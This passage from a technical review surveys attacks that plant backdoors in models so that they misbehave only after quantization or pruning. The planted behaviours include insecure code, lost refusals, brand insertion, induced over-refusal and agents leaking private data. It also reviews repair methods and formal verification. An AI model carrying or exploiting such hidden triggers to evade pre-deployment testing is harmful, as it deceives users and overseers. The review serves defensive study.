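In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to misbehave after quantization. One network sorted small photographs into ten classes. At 32 bits, it put 11.3% of images with a white square in the corner into the attacker's chosen class, close to the 10% expected with ten classes. At 8 bits, it put 99.2% there. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 93.3% before quantization and 91.4% after. In a second network, the rate rose only from 29.3% before quantization to 30.8% at 8 bits, but it reached 96.2% at 4 bits.

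Random weight changes of the same size did much less damage. Hong and colleagues added random noise to 40 clean networks, matched in size to the weight changes made by one of their attacks. Quantization then lowered accuracy by at most 13 percentage points, whereas several of the deliberately trained networks fell to the level of guessing. As in Kaya's experiments on refusal, the direction of the change mattered as well as its size.

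In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) got similar results with TensorFlow Lite, Google's standard commercial software for running models on phones and small devices. It was on more than four billion mobile devices by 2020. After quantization, images with the trigger fooled the networks almost every time. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the original networks, and two of them also missed the active backdoor in the quantized networks. Google's team confirmed that adjusting the software would not help, because the weakness comes from the general design of post-training quantization.

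Egashira and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2024. In their main test, the models wrote code, and a program checked it for four kinds of security flaw. The table gives the percentage of completions in which the checker found no flaws.

| Model | Unmodified original | Attacked original | 8-bit build of the attacked original |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| StarCoder-1B | 64.1 | 79.8 | 23.5 |
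| StarCoder-3B | 70.5 | 82.6 | 2.8 |
| StarCoder-7B | 78.1 | 77.1 | 12.7 |
| Phi-2 | 78.2 | 98.0 | 18.5 |

At full precision, three of the four attacked models wrote safer code than the models they were made from, so they would have scored better on a security test run before compression.

A general quality test would probably not have exposed the StarCoder-3B build either. It solved 19.8% of the problems in a standard programming test, compared with 20.2% for the unmodified original. Its MMLU score also stayed level, but at about 25%, which is what guessing gives on four-option questions, so that score is uninformative. Phi-2's scores fell further. Its MMLU score dropped from 56.8% in the unmodified original to 51.1% in the harmful build, and its programming score from 51.3% to 43.6%. A careful tester might have noticed, though quantizing a model that nobody has tampered with can also lower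 its scores by a few points.

A control experiment on StarCoder-1B helps to rule out ordinary rounding damage as the cause. When the researchers trained the insecure coding out of the model without trying to keep its quantized versions harmful, the smallest security gap between the original and those versions was −3.6 points, compared with 53.2 when they did. Rounding alone did not bring back the insecure code, although it had brought back some unlearned text.

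Prior safety training did not prevent this. Egashira and colleagues made a version of Phi-3-mini, a safety-trained chat model, that mentioned McDonald's in 0.27% of its replies at full precision and in 72.3% at 8 bits. Its MMLU score fell only from 70.6% to 69.7%. They also made a Gemma model that declined 0.7% of ordinary requests at full precision and 39.1% in one 4-bit format, so over-refusal can be planted too. The largest model they tried had 7 billion parameters.

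### Complex formats gave less protection than hoped

The formats in the 2024 experiments round each weight to one of a fixed list of values, based only on the weight itself and the largest weight in its block. It is therefore possible to calculate exactly which full-precision models compress to the same quantized model. In GGUF's k-quants, every weight can affect how its neighbours round, which makes the exact calculation impractical. For a while, this suggested that the formats most people use at home were safer.

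*Mind the Gap*, by Egashira and colleagues, showed that an attacker needs only an estimate of how the weights will round, because the attack still works if some round differently from the plan. The team made a single full-precision version of Llama-3.1-8B that misbehaved when compressed to any of the nine k-quant formats they tested. At full precision, the checker found no flaws in the model's code. After compression, between 11.3% and 44.4% of completions were free of flaws, depending on the format. The largest drop was 88.7 points, at Q3_K_S, and the popular Q4_K_M format scored 36.1%. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.5%.

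The same approach removed refusals. The table shows the percentage of jailbreak prompts that drew a harmful reply.

| Model | Unmodified original | Attacked original | Q4_K_M build of the attacked original |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.0 | 4.3 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.0 | 8.0 | 93.7 |

MMLU would have given almost no warning. The Llama-3.2-3B build scored 61.2%, the same as the unmodified model.

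GPTQ seemed harder to exploit. When Egashira and colleagues tried their GGUF method against GPTQ on a small Qwen model, the model mentioned the planted brand in only 1.1% of replies, against 40.2% under GGUF, though the share of secure code still fell from 96.0% to 42.6%. Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, also ran a small test of their own attack, which succeeded 87% of the time with AWQ and never with GPTQ. They attribute the difference to GPTQ's error correction, which makes the stored value of one weight depend on its neighbours.

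*Widening the Gap* (2026) overcame that protection with the first attack to work consistently on AWQ, GPTQ and the GGUF I-quants, which use calibration text to choose their rounding. The attack covers three kinds of misbehaviour and relies on the outlier effect described earlier, in which one very large weight makes its neighbours round to zero. An attacker who decides where the outliers go can predict which weights will round to zero. Liu and Yan's failure with GPTQ therefore shows the limits of one method of attack. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) strengthens the original approach and reports higher success than earlier attacks.

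The attack is harder when the attacker doesn't know which compression format the user will choose. Dardini and colleagues made translation models that swapped "friend" and "enemy" when translating English military messages into Ukrainian. They aimed the attack at 8-bit rounding and then tried other formats. One model, M2M100, swapped 86.4% of the terms at 8 bits but only about 5% in a 4-bit format called NF4. The other, NLLB, swapped 84.0% at 8 bits and 46.3% in NF4, but only about 5% in two other 4-bit formats. The attacks also lowered the uncompressed models' scores on a standard translation measure by five or six points out of 100, which a strict acceptance test could catch. The messages were generated from templates, which probably made the swap easier to teach.

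A user can't count on such a mismatch, though. The GGUF attack covered nine formats with one file, and the 2024 attack covered three.

### Fine-tuning before compression

People often fine-tune a downloaded model for their own purpose before they quantize it, and this can remove hidden behaviour. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network of one of the 2021 image classifiers, a ResNet18, on a small part of the training data, the success rate of its 8-bit backdoor fell to 11.0%. But when they used the common shortcut of retraining only the last layer for a new task, quantization still reduced accuracy from about 74% at full precision to between 20% and 24%.

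In *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*, Dong, Li and Guo (2025) set out to make the effect survive fine-tuning. Their language models kept their safety behaviour at full precision but became much easier to jailbreak once quantized, and later fine-tuning did not remove the weakness. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of network and different attacks. Users are safer relying on the later result, since an attacker who expects fine-tuning can prepare for it.

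### Pruning as the trigger

Pruning is also many-to-one, because it sets each removed weight to zero whatever its value was. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* exploits this by putting harmful behaviour in the weights that pruning will probably keep, and using the weights it will probably remove to mask that behaviour until the user prunes the model. The attacker has to guess which weights will be removed, but different pruning methods remove largely the same ones, even with different calibration texts.

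The experiments included an unmodified copy of each model, pruned in the same way, so they separate the effects of sabotage from ordinary pruning damage better than most work on quantization does. The table gives the percentage of 300 harmful requests that received a harmful reply.

| Model and pruning | Attacked | Unmodified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unpruned | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| Wanda, 20% of weights | 93.0 | 9.3 |
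| Wanda, 50% | 93.0 | 22.0 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 86.7 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unpruned | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Wanda, 20% of weights | 93.3 | 6.7 |
| Wanda, 50% | 92.3 | 16.3 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 36.0 | 14.3 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 pattern | 19.3 | 18.7 |

Pruning a fifth of the weights changed almost nothing in the unattacked models, but it took the attacked models from nearly always refusing to nearly always complying. Pruning half the weights did some harm even in the unattacked models, so the attack does not account for all of the 93.0% in that row. The attack had no visible effect in the last row. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes, which may disturb the attacker's changes.

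Quantizing the pruned model afterwards did not reduce harmful replies much. For Qwen2.5-7B pruned with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern, the rate fell from 76.7% to 69.3% after 4-bit GPTQ quantization.

### Agents that act on the output

In most of these experiments, a person would read the harmful text and could ignore it, but an agent's output can be a command that other software carries out at once. Liu and Yan made quantization-conditioned backdoors for six agent models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they produced three kinds of misbehaviour, such as calling the wrong tool or inserting a marker into a tool's input.

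At full precision, none of the six misbehaved in the tests. After quantization, the attack's success rate ranged from 76% to 100% across the 18 combinations. Each figure is for whichever of three formats worked best for the attacker, so a user who picked a format at random would face a somewhat lower rate. In a simulated banking task, a quantized agent copied a private account value into an outgoing payment in all 20 trials for each secret, while the full-precision agent never did so in 100 trials. In another demonstration, two servers loaded identical weight files and differed only in a precision setting, and only the 4-bit one misbehaved.

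The attack was harder to build than earlier ones. When Liu and Yan applied the 2024 approach directly, the quantized agents misbehaved as intended but also made about five tool calls where one was expected, which any user would notice. The final versions mostly kept their ordinary skills, although three of the 18 skill scores fell below 80% of the unmodified model's.

These agents misbehave only if the model is quantized and a chosen phrase appears in the input. Without the phrase, the quantized agents never called the planted tool. Even someone who tests the quantized build could therefore miss the backdoor unless the test includes something like the phrase.

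### What an attacker has to control

In the basic version, the attacker controls the weights before release and knows how the common quantization formats work, but has no control over who later quantizes the model, with which program or for what use. The attack depends on the ordinary practice of downloading a promising model, compressing it and relying on tests of the original.

Some versions of the attack work even when the attacker controls only part of the model or its training. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker supplies only the added LoRA matrices for a genuine base model made by someone else, and does not know which quantization settings the user will choose. Hong and colleagues simulated 100 participants training a network together without sharing their data. Five of the participants were malicious, and they raised the success rate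 of a backdoor in the 4-bit version from 20% to 81%.

An attacker can also tamper with the quantization software, an approach that *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* describes in its review of earlier work. The quantized model can then be harmful even if the original came from a trustworthy developer and had nothing hidden in it.

A user who runs a developer's own low-bit release without converting it to another format avoids the later rounding step that most of these attacks depend on. Someone who downloads a stranger's fine-tuned version of a popular model and quantizes it themselves is at much greater risk. Adding noise to the weights before rounding weakened several of the attacks. How well such defences work is discussed with the trials of repairs.

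### Possibility is not frequency

None of these papers reports a case outside research. The researchers made all the harmful models themselves, and Liu and Yan state that they do not claim that any particular public model is poisoned. This is weak reassurance, because a planted model that passed every test at full precision could go unnoticed for a long time, and Egashira and colleagues wrote in 2024 that popular model-sharing platforms entirely lacked thorough testing for such attacks. Nobody has a good estimate of how many planted models exist, and there may be none.

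A success rate such as 93.7% measures how well a deliberate attack by skilled researchers worked, not the chance that a downloaded Q4_K_M file will answer harmful requests. The relevant evidence for that chance comes from builds of models that nobody has tampered with, such as the Q4_K_M builds in Kadadekar's audit, whose refusal rates changed little. Averaging attacked models with these would give a meaningless figure.

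Ordinary compression damage can also be mistaken for sabotage. One of Kadadekar's GPTQ builds lost refusals on a similar scale to some of the sabotaged ones, but there is no reason to suspect sabotage in a popular model that its auditor compressed with ordinary tools. A large loss of refusals after compression is a reason not to use the build, whatever caused it. An investigator would need more evidence to call it an attack, such as an earlier copy of the same model that keeps its refusals when compressed in exactly the same way.

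## Trials of repairs

Repairing a compressed model that has lost refusals can also show where the damage lies. If restoring one component brings refusals back, and restoring a random component of the same size does not, the damage was probably in the first component. The cache experiments came close to this test when returning two layers to 16 bits recovered nearly all of one model's refusals. Repairs that retrain the model are harder to interpret, because the model may learn new refusal behaviour instead of recovering what it lost.

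### Patching a quantized model

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first measured how the quantization method and its data affect refusal. Three of the methods tested, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, fine-tune the model on example conversations while quantizing it. The examples were ten harmless conversations, ten that taught the model to comply without containing harmful requests, or ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that drew a harmful reply from quantized versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The rate before quantization was 0.3%.

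| Method | Harmless data, 8 bits | Harmless data, 4 bits | Compliance data, 4 bits | Harmful data, 4 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AQLM | 17.1 | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1 | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| QLoRA | 41.7 | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

The number of bits made little difference, which suggests that the fine-tuning caused most of the damage. Testing a copy fine-tuned on the same data but left at 16 bits would confirm or rule this out.

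AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so the researchers tested it with a decoding attack, which changes the sampling settings to make harmful replies more likely. Under this attack, the 4-bit build complied with 42.4% of requests and the original model with 25.1%. The 25.1% is the right baseline, rather than the 0.3% the original scored in the ordinary test, because it was measured under the same settings as the 4-bit result.

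To repair a build, Chen and colleagues give the same prompts to the original and the build, label the original's replies as better, and train the build with direct preference optimization. They update only the weights that seem to matter most, scoring each weight *W* by

$$I(W) = \left| W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} \right|$$

which estimates how much the loss *L* on the chosen replies would change if the weight were zero. By default they update the top 60% and recalculate the ranking as training proceeds.

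When tuned on harmless prompts, the patch cut the 4-bit Llama's rate of harmful replies from 42.2% to 1.8% and took 1.2 hours of GPU time. The test used AdvBench, and the harmless prompts came from a different collection. In the experiments with harmful data, AdvBench supplied both the training examples and the test, and the patched model still complied with about 14% of harmful requests.

Updating only the top 20% of weights left 13.9% of replies harmful, while updating every weight left 1.6% and took 2.1 hours. Selecting weights mainly saved time, and these results don't show that refusal depends on a small set of them. The patched model also scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, compared with 6.65 for the original, so the training did more than reverse the quantization damage.

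For AWQ, the researchers skipped the training and kept the selected weights at 16 bits. This lowered harmful replies under the decoding attack from 42.4% to 25.0%, almost exactly the original model's rate. But if they used the default setting, which selects 60% of the weights, the nominally 4-bit build averages 11.2 bits per weight, like the critical-weight builds described earlier. Keeping a random 60% at 16 bits would test whether the choice of weights mattered.

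### Changing the quantizer's objective

Wee and colleagues try to prevent the damage by changing what quantization minimizes. Their method adjusts how the software scales and rotates the weights before rounding. It compares the build's token probabilities *p_Q* with those of the safety-trained original, *p_F*, and of the base model from before that training, *p_B*:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(p_F \,\Vert\, p_Q) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_B \,\Vert\, p_Q)$$

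The first term pulls the compressed model towards the original, and the second pushes it away from the base model. The method uses an α of 0.75 and calculates the second term only on the 500 tokens where the two reference models differ most. It calibrates on 128 passages from Wikipedia, so it needs no harmful prompts.

With weights and activations both quantized to 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5% for the best rival method and 62.6% for the original model. The gain over the best rival was only 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. Quantizing Llama-2-7B took 26 minutes instead of 22, but the quantized model runs no slower.

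Even the 2.6-point gain may be somewhat inflated. The researchers tried several values of α and several token counts on Llama-3.1-8B, and the settings they adopted had the highest SafetyBench score for this version of the loss. Neighbouring settings often differed by a point or more. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam and does not measure refusals. The main evidence on refusals is a single AdvBench comparison on Qwen2-7B, where the new method did better than the other methods.

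The loss can also push a build past the original, further from the base model. Suppose the original starts a reply with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10%, while the base model does so 20% and 80% of the time. A build that matches the original exactly has a loss of −1.02, but one that starts with "I" 99% of the time has a lower loss, −2.24. Wee and colleagues state that an exact match gives the lowest loss when α is 1 and all tokens are included. In the same example, however, the exact match then has a loss of −1.36 and the 99% build has −3.04. That version of the loss raised perplexity to about 69,000 in their experiments. Restricting the loss to 500 tokens kept perplexity stable, but overshooting the original can still lower the loss.

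### Restoring refusals that fine-tuning removed

Quantization can also bring refusals back. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) started with chat models that had become less safe when fine-tuned on data containing some harmful examples. In the original safety-trained models, a linear classifier could use the activations in every layer to tell harmful from harmless requests with more than 90% accuracy. Fine-tuning moved the activations for the two kinds of request closer together.

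The method trains one such classifier per layer on the safety-trained model, then chooses the quantization settings for the fine-tuned model with two aims. For harmless requests, it keeps each layer's output close to its value before quantization. For harmful ones, it minimizes

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{h}+b)}\right)$$

where **h** is the activation and **w** and *b* define the classifier's boundary. An activation with a score of −3, on the harmless side, adds 3.05 to the loss, while one with a score of 3 adds only 0.05.

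The table shows results at 8 bits for models whose fine-tuning data were 10% harmful. General accuracy is the MMLU score.

| Model | Harmful replies (%), fine-tuned → repaired | MMLU (%), fine-tuned → repaired |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.2 → 8.7 | 48.3 → 47.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1 → 4.0 | 68.8 → 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 → 5.8 | 74.3 → 72.8 |

The repair took 1.4 hours and 7 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model, or about 40 minutes on a faster consumer card. Tan and colleagues tuned it on 150 harmful requests from one collection, BeaverTails, and tested it on harmful requests from another, AdvBench, so memorized prompts are unlikely to explain the result.

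The repaired Llama gave harmful replies 13.6% of the time with 4-bit weights. With 4-bit activations as well, the rate fell to 2.9%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 28.4% and the replies became less coherent. Tan and colleagues call the 2.9% rate meaningless.

The experiment shows that moving activations across the boundary can restore refusal. But fine-tuning may not have removed refusals by blurring the boundary, since adding a strong enough refusal signal might restore them whatever the cause.

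### Training refusal to withstand disturbance

A developer can also strengthen the original before anyone compresses it. In Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, the approach is 100 steps of ordinary safety training followed by a short refinement on randomly disturbed weights. Each refinement step adds a random disturbance **v** to the weights **θ**, subtracts the same disturbance, and compares the two losses:

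$$\mathbf{g} = \frac{f(\boldsymbol{\theta}+\beta\mathbf{v})-f(\boldsymbol{\theta}-\beta\mathbf{v})}{2\beta}\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here β sets the size of the disturbance, and each step moves the weights slightly in the direction opposite to **g**. Over many steps, this lowers the average loss around the current weights, where a rounded copy is likely to lie. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests to which Llama-3-8B gave a harmful reply.

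| Condition | Original | After safety training | After refinement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 bits | 10.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| Strong random weight noise | 16.7 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. Before it, 4-bit weights raised the rate of harmful replies by 10.3 percentage points; afterwards they raised it by 2.3. This fits the earlier account of margins, since more safety training should make the model refuse by a wider margin. The refinement brought no further improvement on this test with 4-bit weights alone. The test seems to have used about 300 prompts, so with 4-bit activations the refinement led to roughly seven fewer harmful replies. The drop was larger when a second judge, Llama Guard 3, was used, from 25.0% to 17.7%.

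Refinement increased training time by only 13%. Liu and colleagues concentrate it on the layers that seem most sensitive to disturbance, but with 4-bit weights, 6.7% of replies were harmful after refinement without selecting layers, compared with 9.0% with selection.

Their measurements of the untrained original also suggest that rounding does more than add noise. Four-bit weights raised perplexity from 8.3 to 9.0 and harmful replies by 10.3 points, while the strong random noise raised perplexity to 20.8 but harmful replies by only 6.0 points. Unlike in Kaya's controls, the noise did not match the rounding error in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

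### Restored refusals or extra ones

A repaired build may give fewer harmful replies only because it refuses more of everything, so a lower rate of harmful replies does not show that the repair restored the original's decisions. The main results for these four methods include no test of over-refusal and no separate results by language. MMLU, MT-Bench and perplexity cannot replace a test of over-refusal, because a model can do well on all three and still decline harmless requests that sound alarming. The risk of over-refusal is clearest for *Q-realign*, which deliberately pushes activations towards refusal, and for the loss that can overshoot. A better test would count how often the repaired build refuses requests the original answered and how often it answers requests the original refused, using harmful and harmless requests in several languages.

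### Why noise disrupts planted behaviour

Repairing a deliberately planted fault is a different problem, because the attacker has chosen weights that produce a harmful model when rounded. Adding a little random noise to the weights before rounding often prevents this. A likely reason is that the attacker has to make the original model behave well while keeping each weight inside the interval that rounds to the harmful value. Training under that constraint can leave weights at the edges of their intervals, where a little noise can change the values they round to.

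In the earlier example, every weight between 0.50 and about 0.64 rounded to 4/7. If good behaviour requires a lower weight, training lowers it to 0.50 and stops there. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 then pushes it below 0.50 about half the time, so it rounds to 3/7, a change in the direction good behaviour required. A weight in the middle of the interval still rounds to 4/7, so the noise changes few ordinary weights.

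The amount of noise matters. *ReQOR* reports tests on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, three attacks and three planted behaviours: inserting a brand name, refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. Noise of 0.0001 left attack success as high as 47.6%. Noise of 0.001 lowered it to 10.9% or less, and noise of 0.01 reduced MMLU accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. Even noise of 0.001 sometimes did serious damage. In one 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, it cut MMLU accuracy from 59.9% to 31.7%, a loss that is not visible in the averages.

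### Restoring the main directions of error

*ReQOR* uses the original model to guide its repair, assuming that the original behaves well. For each module (a set of weights that turns one vector into another), the method feeds the same input to the original and quantized versions and subtracts the outputs. The input is the same so that errors from earlier layers don't mix with the module's own. The inputs come from the quantized model as it answers 50 harmless prompts.

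The method then finds the directions in which the outputs differ most and corrects only those. Suppose the original module gives (3, 1) and the quantized one (1, 0.9), and that most differences lie along the first coordinate. Correcting that direction gives (3, 0.9). In general, if the columns of **B** are the chosen directions, the repaired output is

$$f_{\text{repaired}}(\mathbf{x}) = f_Q(\mathbf{x}) + \bigl(f_F(\mathbf{x})-f_Q(\mathbf{x})\bigr)\mathbf{B}\mathbf{B}^{\mathsf{T}}$$

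where *f_F* and *f_Q* are the original and quantized modules. Two small added matrices perform the correction, so the user no longer needs the original once the repair is built.

The table compares this with other defences, all rerun by the same researchers. QVec shifts the weights against the change quantization causes, FlipGuard alters the weights with the largest rounding errors, and QuantGuard learns whether to round each weight up or down. The second column gives the worst result among 36 combinations of model, attack and behaviour, each averaged over three formats. The last column covers the outlier attack from *Widening the Gap*.

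| Defence | Highest attack success (%) | Change in MMLU (points) | Outlier attack success (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100.0 | – | 68.2 |
| Noise of 0.001 | 10.9 | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.7 |
| QVec | 6.2 | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.6 |
| FlipGuard | 33.1 | −2.9 to −0.4 | – |
| QuantGuard | 63.0 | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4 |
| Restoring 32 directions | 11.8 | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.9 |
| Restoring all observed directions | 11.3 | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3 |

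QuantGuard's 63.0% comes from a Gemma model that the attack had already broken: even the original scored only about 25% on MMLU. QuantGuard's next-worst result was 3.8%. QVec and FlipGuard may do better in practice than they did here, because their designers choose settings by watching attack success, whereas the researchers fixed the settings in advance.

The outlier attack defeats the older defences by enlarging the rounding step. If one huge weight raises the step to 1.0, for example, a neighbouring weight of 0.31 rounds to zero, and adding noise of 0.001 won't move it to the boundary at 0.5. Choosing the rounding direction doesn't help much, because the only choices are 0 and 1. Restoring the module's output avoids this limit, because the correction isn't restricted to the values that rounding allows.

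Restoring the 32 main directions raised average memory use from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB, while restoring every observed direction raised it to 4.90 GiB. In three test cases, restoring the 32 main directions eliminated the planted behaviour, while restoring 32 random ones left attack success rates between 12% and 85%. This is better evidence about where the damage lies than the other repairs give. But the main directions contain more of the error by design, so the difference could come from how much error was corrected rather than which directions were restored.

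The harmless prompts used for calibration came from the same collection as the tests for brand names and over-refusal, but the examples did not overlap. The harmful requests came from AdvBench. Calibrating on dialogue, mathematics or programming also eliminated the behaviour in the three cases. The repair sometimes fell short on over-refusal, one of the planted behaviours. One 8-bit build of Qwen2.5-1.5B still refused 30.7% of harmless requests after the full repair, compared with 1.3% after QuantGuard and none for the original model.

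A repair that makes a compressed model behave like the original also reproduces the original's faults. One attacked Gemma model already answered 66.7% of harmful requests at full precision, and its fully repaired 8-bit build answered 70.7%. The study reports this case in its detailed results but excludes it from its averages.

None of the attacks was designed to evade this repair. *ReQOR* acknowledges that an attacker could try to make the differences small on harmless inputs so that calibration would miss them. Liu and Yan's agents would be a natural test because they misbehave only when a chosen phrase appears, and 50 ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain it. Even without such an attacker, zero harmful replies to 150 requests is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2% on similar requests, and it doesn't limit how high the rate could be on other kinds of request.

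## Machine-checked proofs about quantized networks

A proof can show how a model will behave on every input in a set defined in advance, while a test on 150 requests shows only how it handled those 150. Researchers have produced such proofs for small quantized networks, mostly image classifiers. They usually prove robustness, which means that no small change to an image's pixels alters the label. If each of 784 pixels can stay the same or move one shade lighter or darker, a single proof covers up to 3^784 versions of the image, or about 10^374, which is far too many to test.

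Searching for bad inputs is a weaker check than a proof because the search can miss some. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, compared their exact method with a standard attack algorithm. On a 7-bit network, the algorithm found no attack for about a tenth of the images that the exact method had shown to be vulnerable.

### A property that rounding breaks

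Suppose a network has one input *x*, between 0 and 1, and two output neurons, A = 0.35*x* + 0.35 and B = 0.65*x*. It chooses whichever output is larger. The difference A − B is 0.35 − 0.30*x*, which is at least 0.05, so in real arithmetic the network chooses A for every permitted input.

Rounding each number to the nearest quarter changes A to 0.25*x* + 0.25 and B to 0.75*x*. A − B is then 0.25 − 0.5*x*, so the network chooses B whenever *x* is above 0.5. No number moved by more than 0.10, but the errors lowered A and raised B.

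A proof about a quantized network therefore has to use the arithmetic that the network runs on. This is called bit-precise verification.

### Turning a network into a formula

One way to do this is with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which takes a formula with unknowns and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. In bit-vector formulas, the unknowns are fixed-length strings of bits, combined using processor operations such as adding, multiplying, shifting and comparing. To prove a property, researchers give the solver a formula that describes the network and states that the property fails for some input. If no values make the formula true, the property holds for every input, and any values that do are a counterexample.

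In Giacobbe and colleagues' encoding, every number is an integer that counts multiples of 2^−F, where *F* is the number of bits after the binary point. A neuron with weights *w_j*, inputs *x_j* and bias *b* then computes

$$s = \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad t = b + \left\lfloor \frac{s}{2^F} \right\rfloor, \qquad y = \min(\max(t, 0), M)$$

The first step adds the products exactly. Multiplying two numbers with *F* fractional bits gives a product with 2*F*, so the second step shifts the sum right by *F* places and rounds it by dropping the remainder. The third step, saturation, replaces negative values with 0 and values above the maximum *M* with *M*. The formula expresses this step as an if-then-else.

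In the example, quarters correspond to *F* = 2. The input becomes an integer *X* from 0 to 4, and the outputs are A = 1 + ⌊*X*/4⌋ and B = ⌊3*X*/4⌋. When the solver searches for an *X* that makes B larger than A, it can return 3, which stands for *x* = 0.75 and gives A = 1 and B = 2. If *X* is limited to at most 2, the solver proves that B never exceeds A.

The order of the additions affects the solver's speed but not the result. For a 6-bit network with 890 neurons, adding the products in a balanced tree instead of one after another cut the median time per image from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. At 10 bits, even the balanced tree took almost nine hours.

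### Why a proof at one precision does not carry over

Adding bits does not always bring a network closer to its original behaviour. If ties round up, the number 5/16, or 0.3125, rounds to 0.5 with one bit after the binary point, 0.25 with two and 0.375 with three. A decision that needs a value above 0.3 would hold with one bit, fail with two and hold again with three. Giacobbe and colleagues built a small network whose robustness follows this pattern.

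They also found reversals in a trained network when they compared its real-number version with five quantized ones on 244 handwritten digits. At 6 bits, 25.0% of the images were robust in the real-number version but not in the quantized one. Much of that was probably due to a general loss of accuracy, since accuracy on the same images fell from 94.7% before quantization to 73.4%. At 10 bits, accuracy was intact and robustness differed on only two images (0.8%), one robust only in the real-number version and the other only in the quantized one. Some images were robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10.

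*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) also reports properties that hold at some bit widths and fail at others, and suggests that these properties were close to failing anyway. This resembles the way small-margin decisions flip in language models.

Giacobbe and colleagues also used the method to measure bias. They put two copies of a network that predicts mathematics scores into one formula, and gave the copies inputs describing students who were identical except for gender. The largest possible gap between the two predictions was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits. The average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points throughout, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the change.

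### How hard the problem is in theory

Verifying a network in real arithmetic, with linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long that takes. It contains all the NP problems and probably harder ones. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

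*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) proved that verifying quantized networks against bit-vector conditions is PSPACE-hard. The proof translates logical statements such as "for every *a* there is a *b* such that…" into networks. A statement with *k* "for every" variables has 2^*k* cases, and the proof gives each case its own bit inside one number, so twenty such variables would need numbers about a million bits wide.

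Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that verifying a network that is already quantized is NP-complete, as in real arithmetic, even with bit-vector conditions. They call it a widespread misunderstanding that quantization itself makes verification harder, although the PSPACE result seems to imply this. They attribute the extra difficulty to the richer conditions, but their own results show that it also requires a bit width supplied separately from the network, as a short number that can specify an enormous width. A 4-bit build does not have million-bit numbers, so NP-completeness is still an obstacle to verifying one, but the PSPACE result is not.

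### Faster exact methods

Henzinger and colleagues also made the SMT approach faster. They first calculate a range for each neuron and use it to delete if-then-else branches that can never apply. They also give each variable only as many bits as its range requires, and reuse multiplications, for example by shifting 3*x* one place to the left to get 6*x*.

The test network had 52,650 parameters at 6 bits. When each pixel could change by one shade, the improved method settled all 99 cases. When each could change by four, it settled 54 of 97, while the earlier encoding settled one. Nearly all of the gain comes from deleting branches. Without that step, the method settled 88 cases across all the tests instead of 318, while leaving out either of the other two changes reduced the total by no more than three. The reported speed-up of three orders of magnitude comes partly from a newer underlying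 solver. When both methods used the same solver, the median time fell by a factor of about 560.

*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) replaced bit-vector formulas with integer linear programming, which searches for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. A quantized neuron's output rises in steps as its input increases. QVIP encodes these steps with extra yes-or-no variables, using at most four constraints per neuron. On networks with 858 to 894 neurons, it was about a hundred times faster than Henzinger and colleagues' tool and could handle changes of up to 30 shades per pixel.

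In these tests, networks with quantization-aware training were more robust at higher bit widths. That is a trend across many images, so it doesn't show that a proof about one image at 8 bits also holds at 6.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

A developer with a well-tested original may want to prove that the quantized version stays close to it. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, define a quantization error bound ε for a set of inputs *R*. The bound holds if

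$$\lvert \widehat{N}(x) - N(x) \rvert < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in R$$

where *N* is the original network and *N̂* the quantized one.

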